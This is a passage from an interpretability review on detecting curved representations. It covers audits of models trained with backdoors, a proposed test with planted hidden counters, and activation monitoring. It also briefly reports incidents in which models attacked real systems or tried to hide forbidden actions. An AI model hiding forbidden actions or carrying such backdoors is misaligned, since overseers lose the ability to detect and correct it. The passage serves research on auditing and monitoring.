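The obvious way to compare the methods is to plant a mechanism in a network and see whether auditors who do not know about it can find it. Fel and colleagues planted shapes in synthetic vectors, not in a network that computes with them. Dooms and colleagues report no test with a planted mechanism, and the main demonstration by Braun and colleagues uses a language model whose mechanisms nobody knows.

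The closest tests use single neurons. Shone and Dunlap studied open models that researchers had trained to misbehave, for example with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Comparing each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. But an auditor often doesn't have the original model, and none of these behaviours was designed to depend on a curved representation.

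A more relevant test would be to train models to change their behaviour when a hidden count reaches a certain value. The researchers could locate the count's curve with labels and confirm it with interventions. Auditors would then look for the curve without knowing what the models count, using SAEs, blocks, bilinear units or pieces of the weights. Some models should have no planted count, to measure how often each method produces a false positive. The time the auditors need would be as informative as their success rate.

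### Anthropic's change of priorities

While these methods were appearing, two of the largest interpretability teams moved away from explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay that Engels co-wrote, the Google DeepMind team says it has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly and measure progress on. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to decompose models into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

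One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

Both reasons concern what safety work needs now, and neither implies that complete decomposition is impossible. For curved representations, the change has mixed effects. If more reasoning happens inside the model, an unexpected curve could hide more computation. Monitors that rely on labelled examples will mostly detect what someone has already thought to label. Investigations are easier because researchers know from the incident what the model did, so they can compare similar situations in which it did and did not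 misbehave. This lets them label a variable that was previously unknown. An auditor trying to rule out a hidden search before anything has gone wrong has no incident to get labels from.
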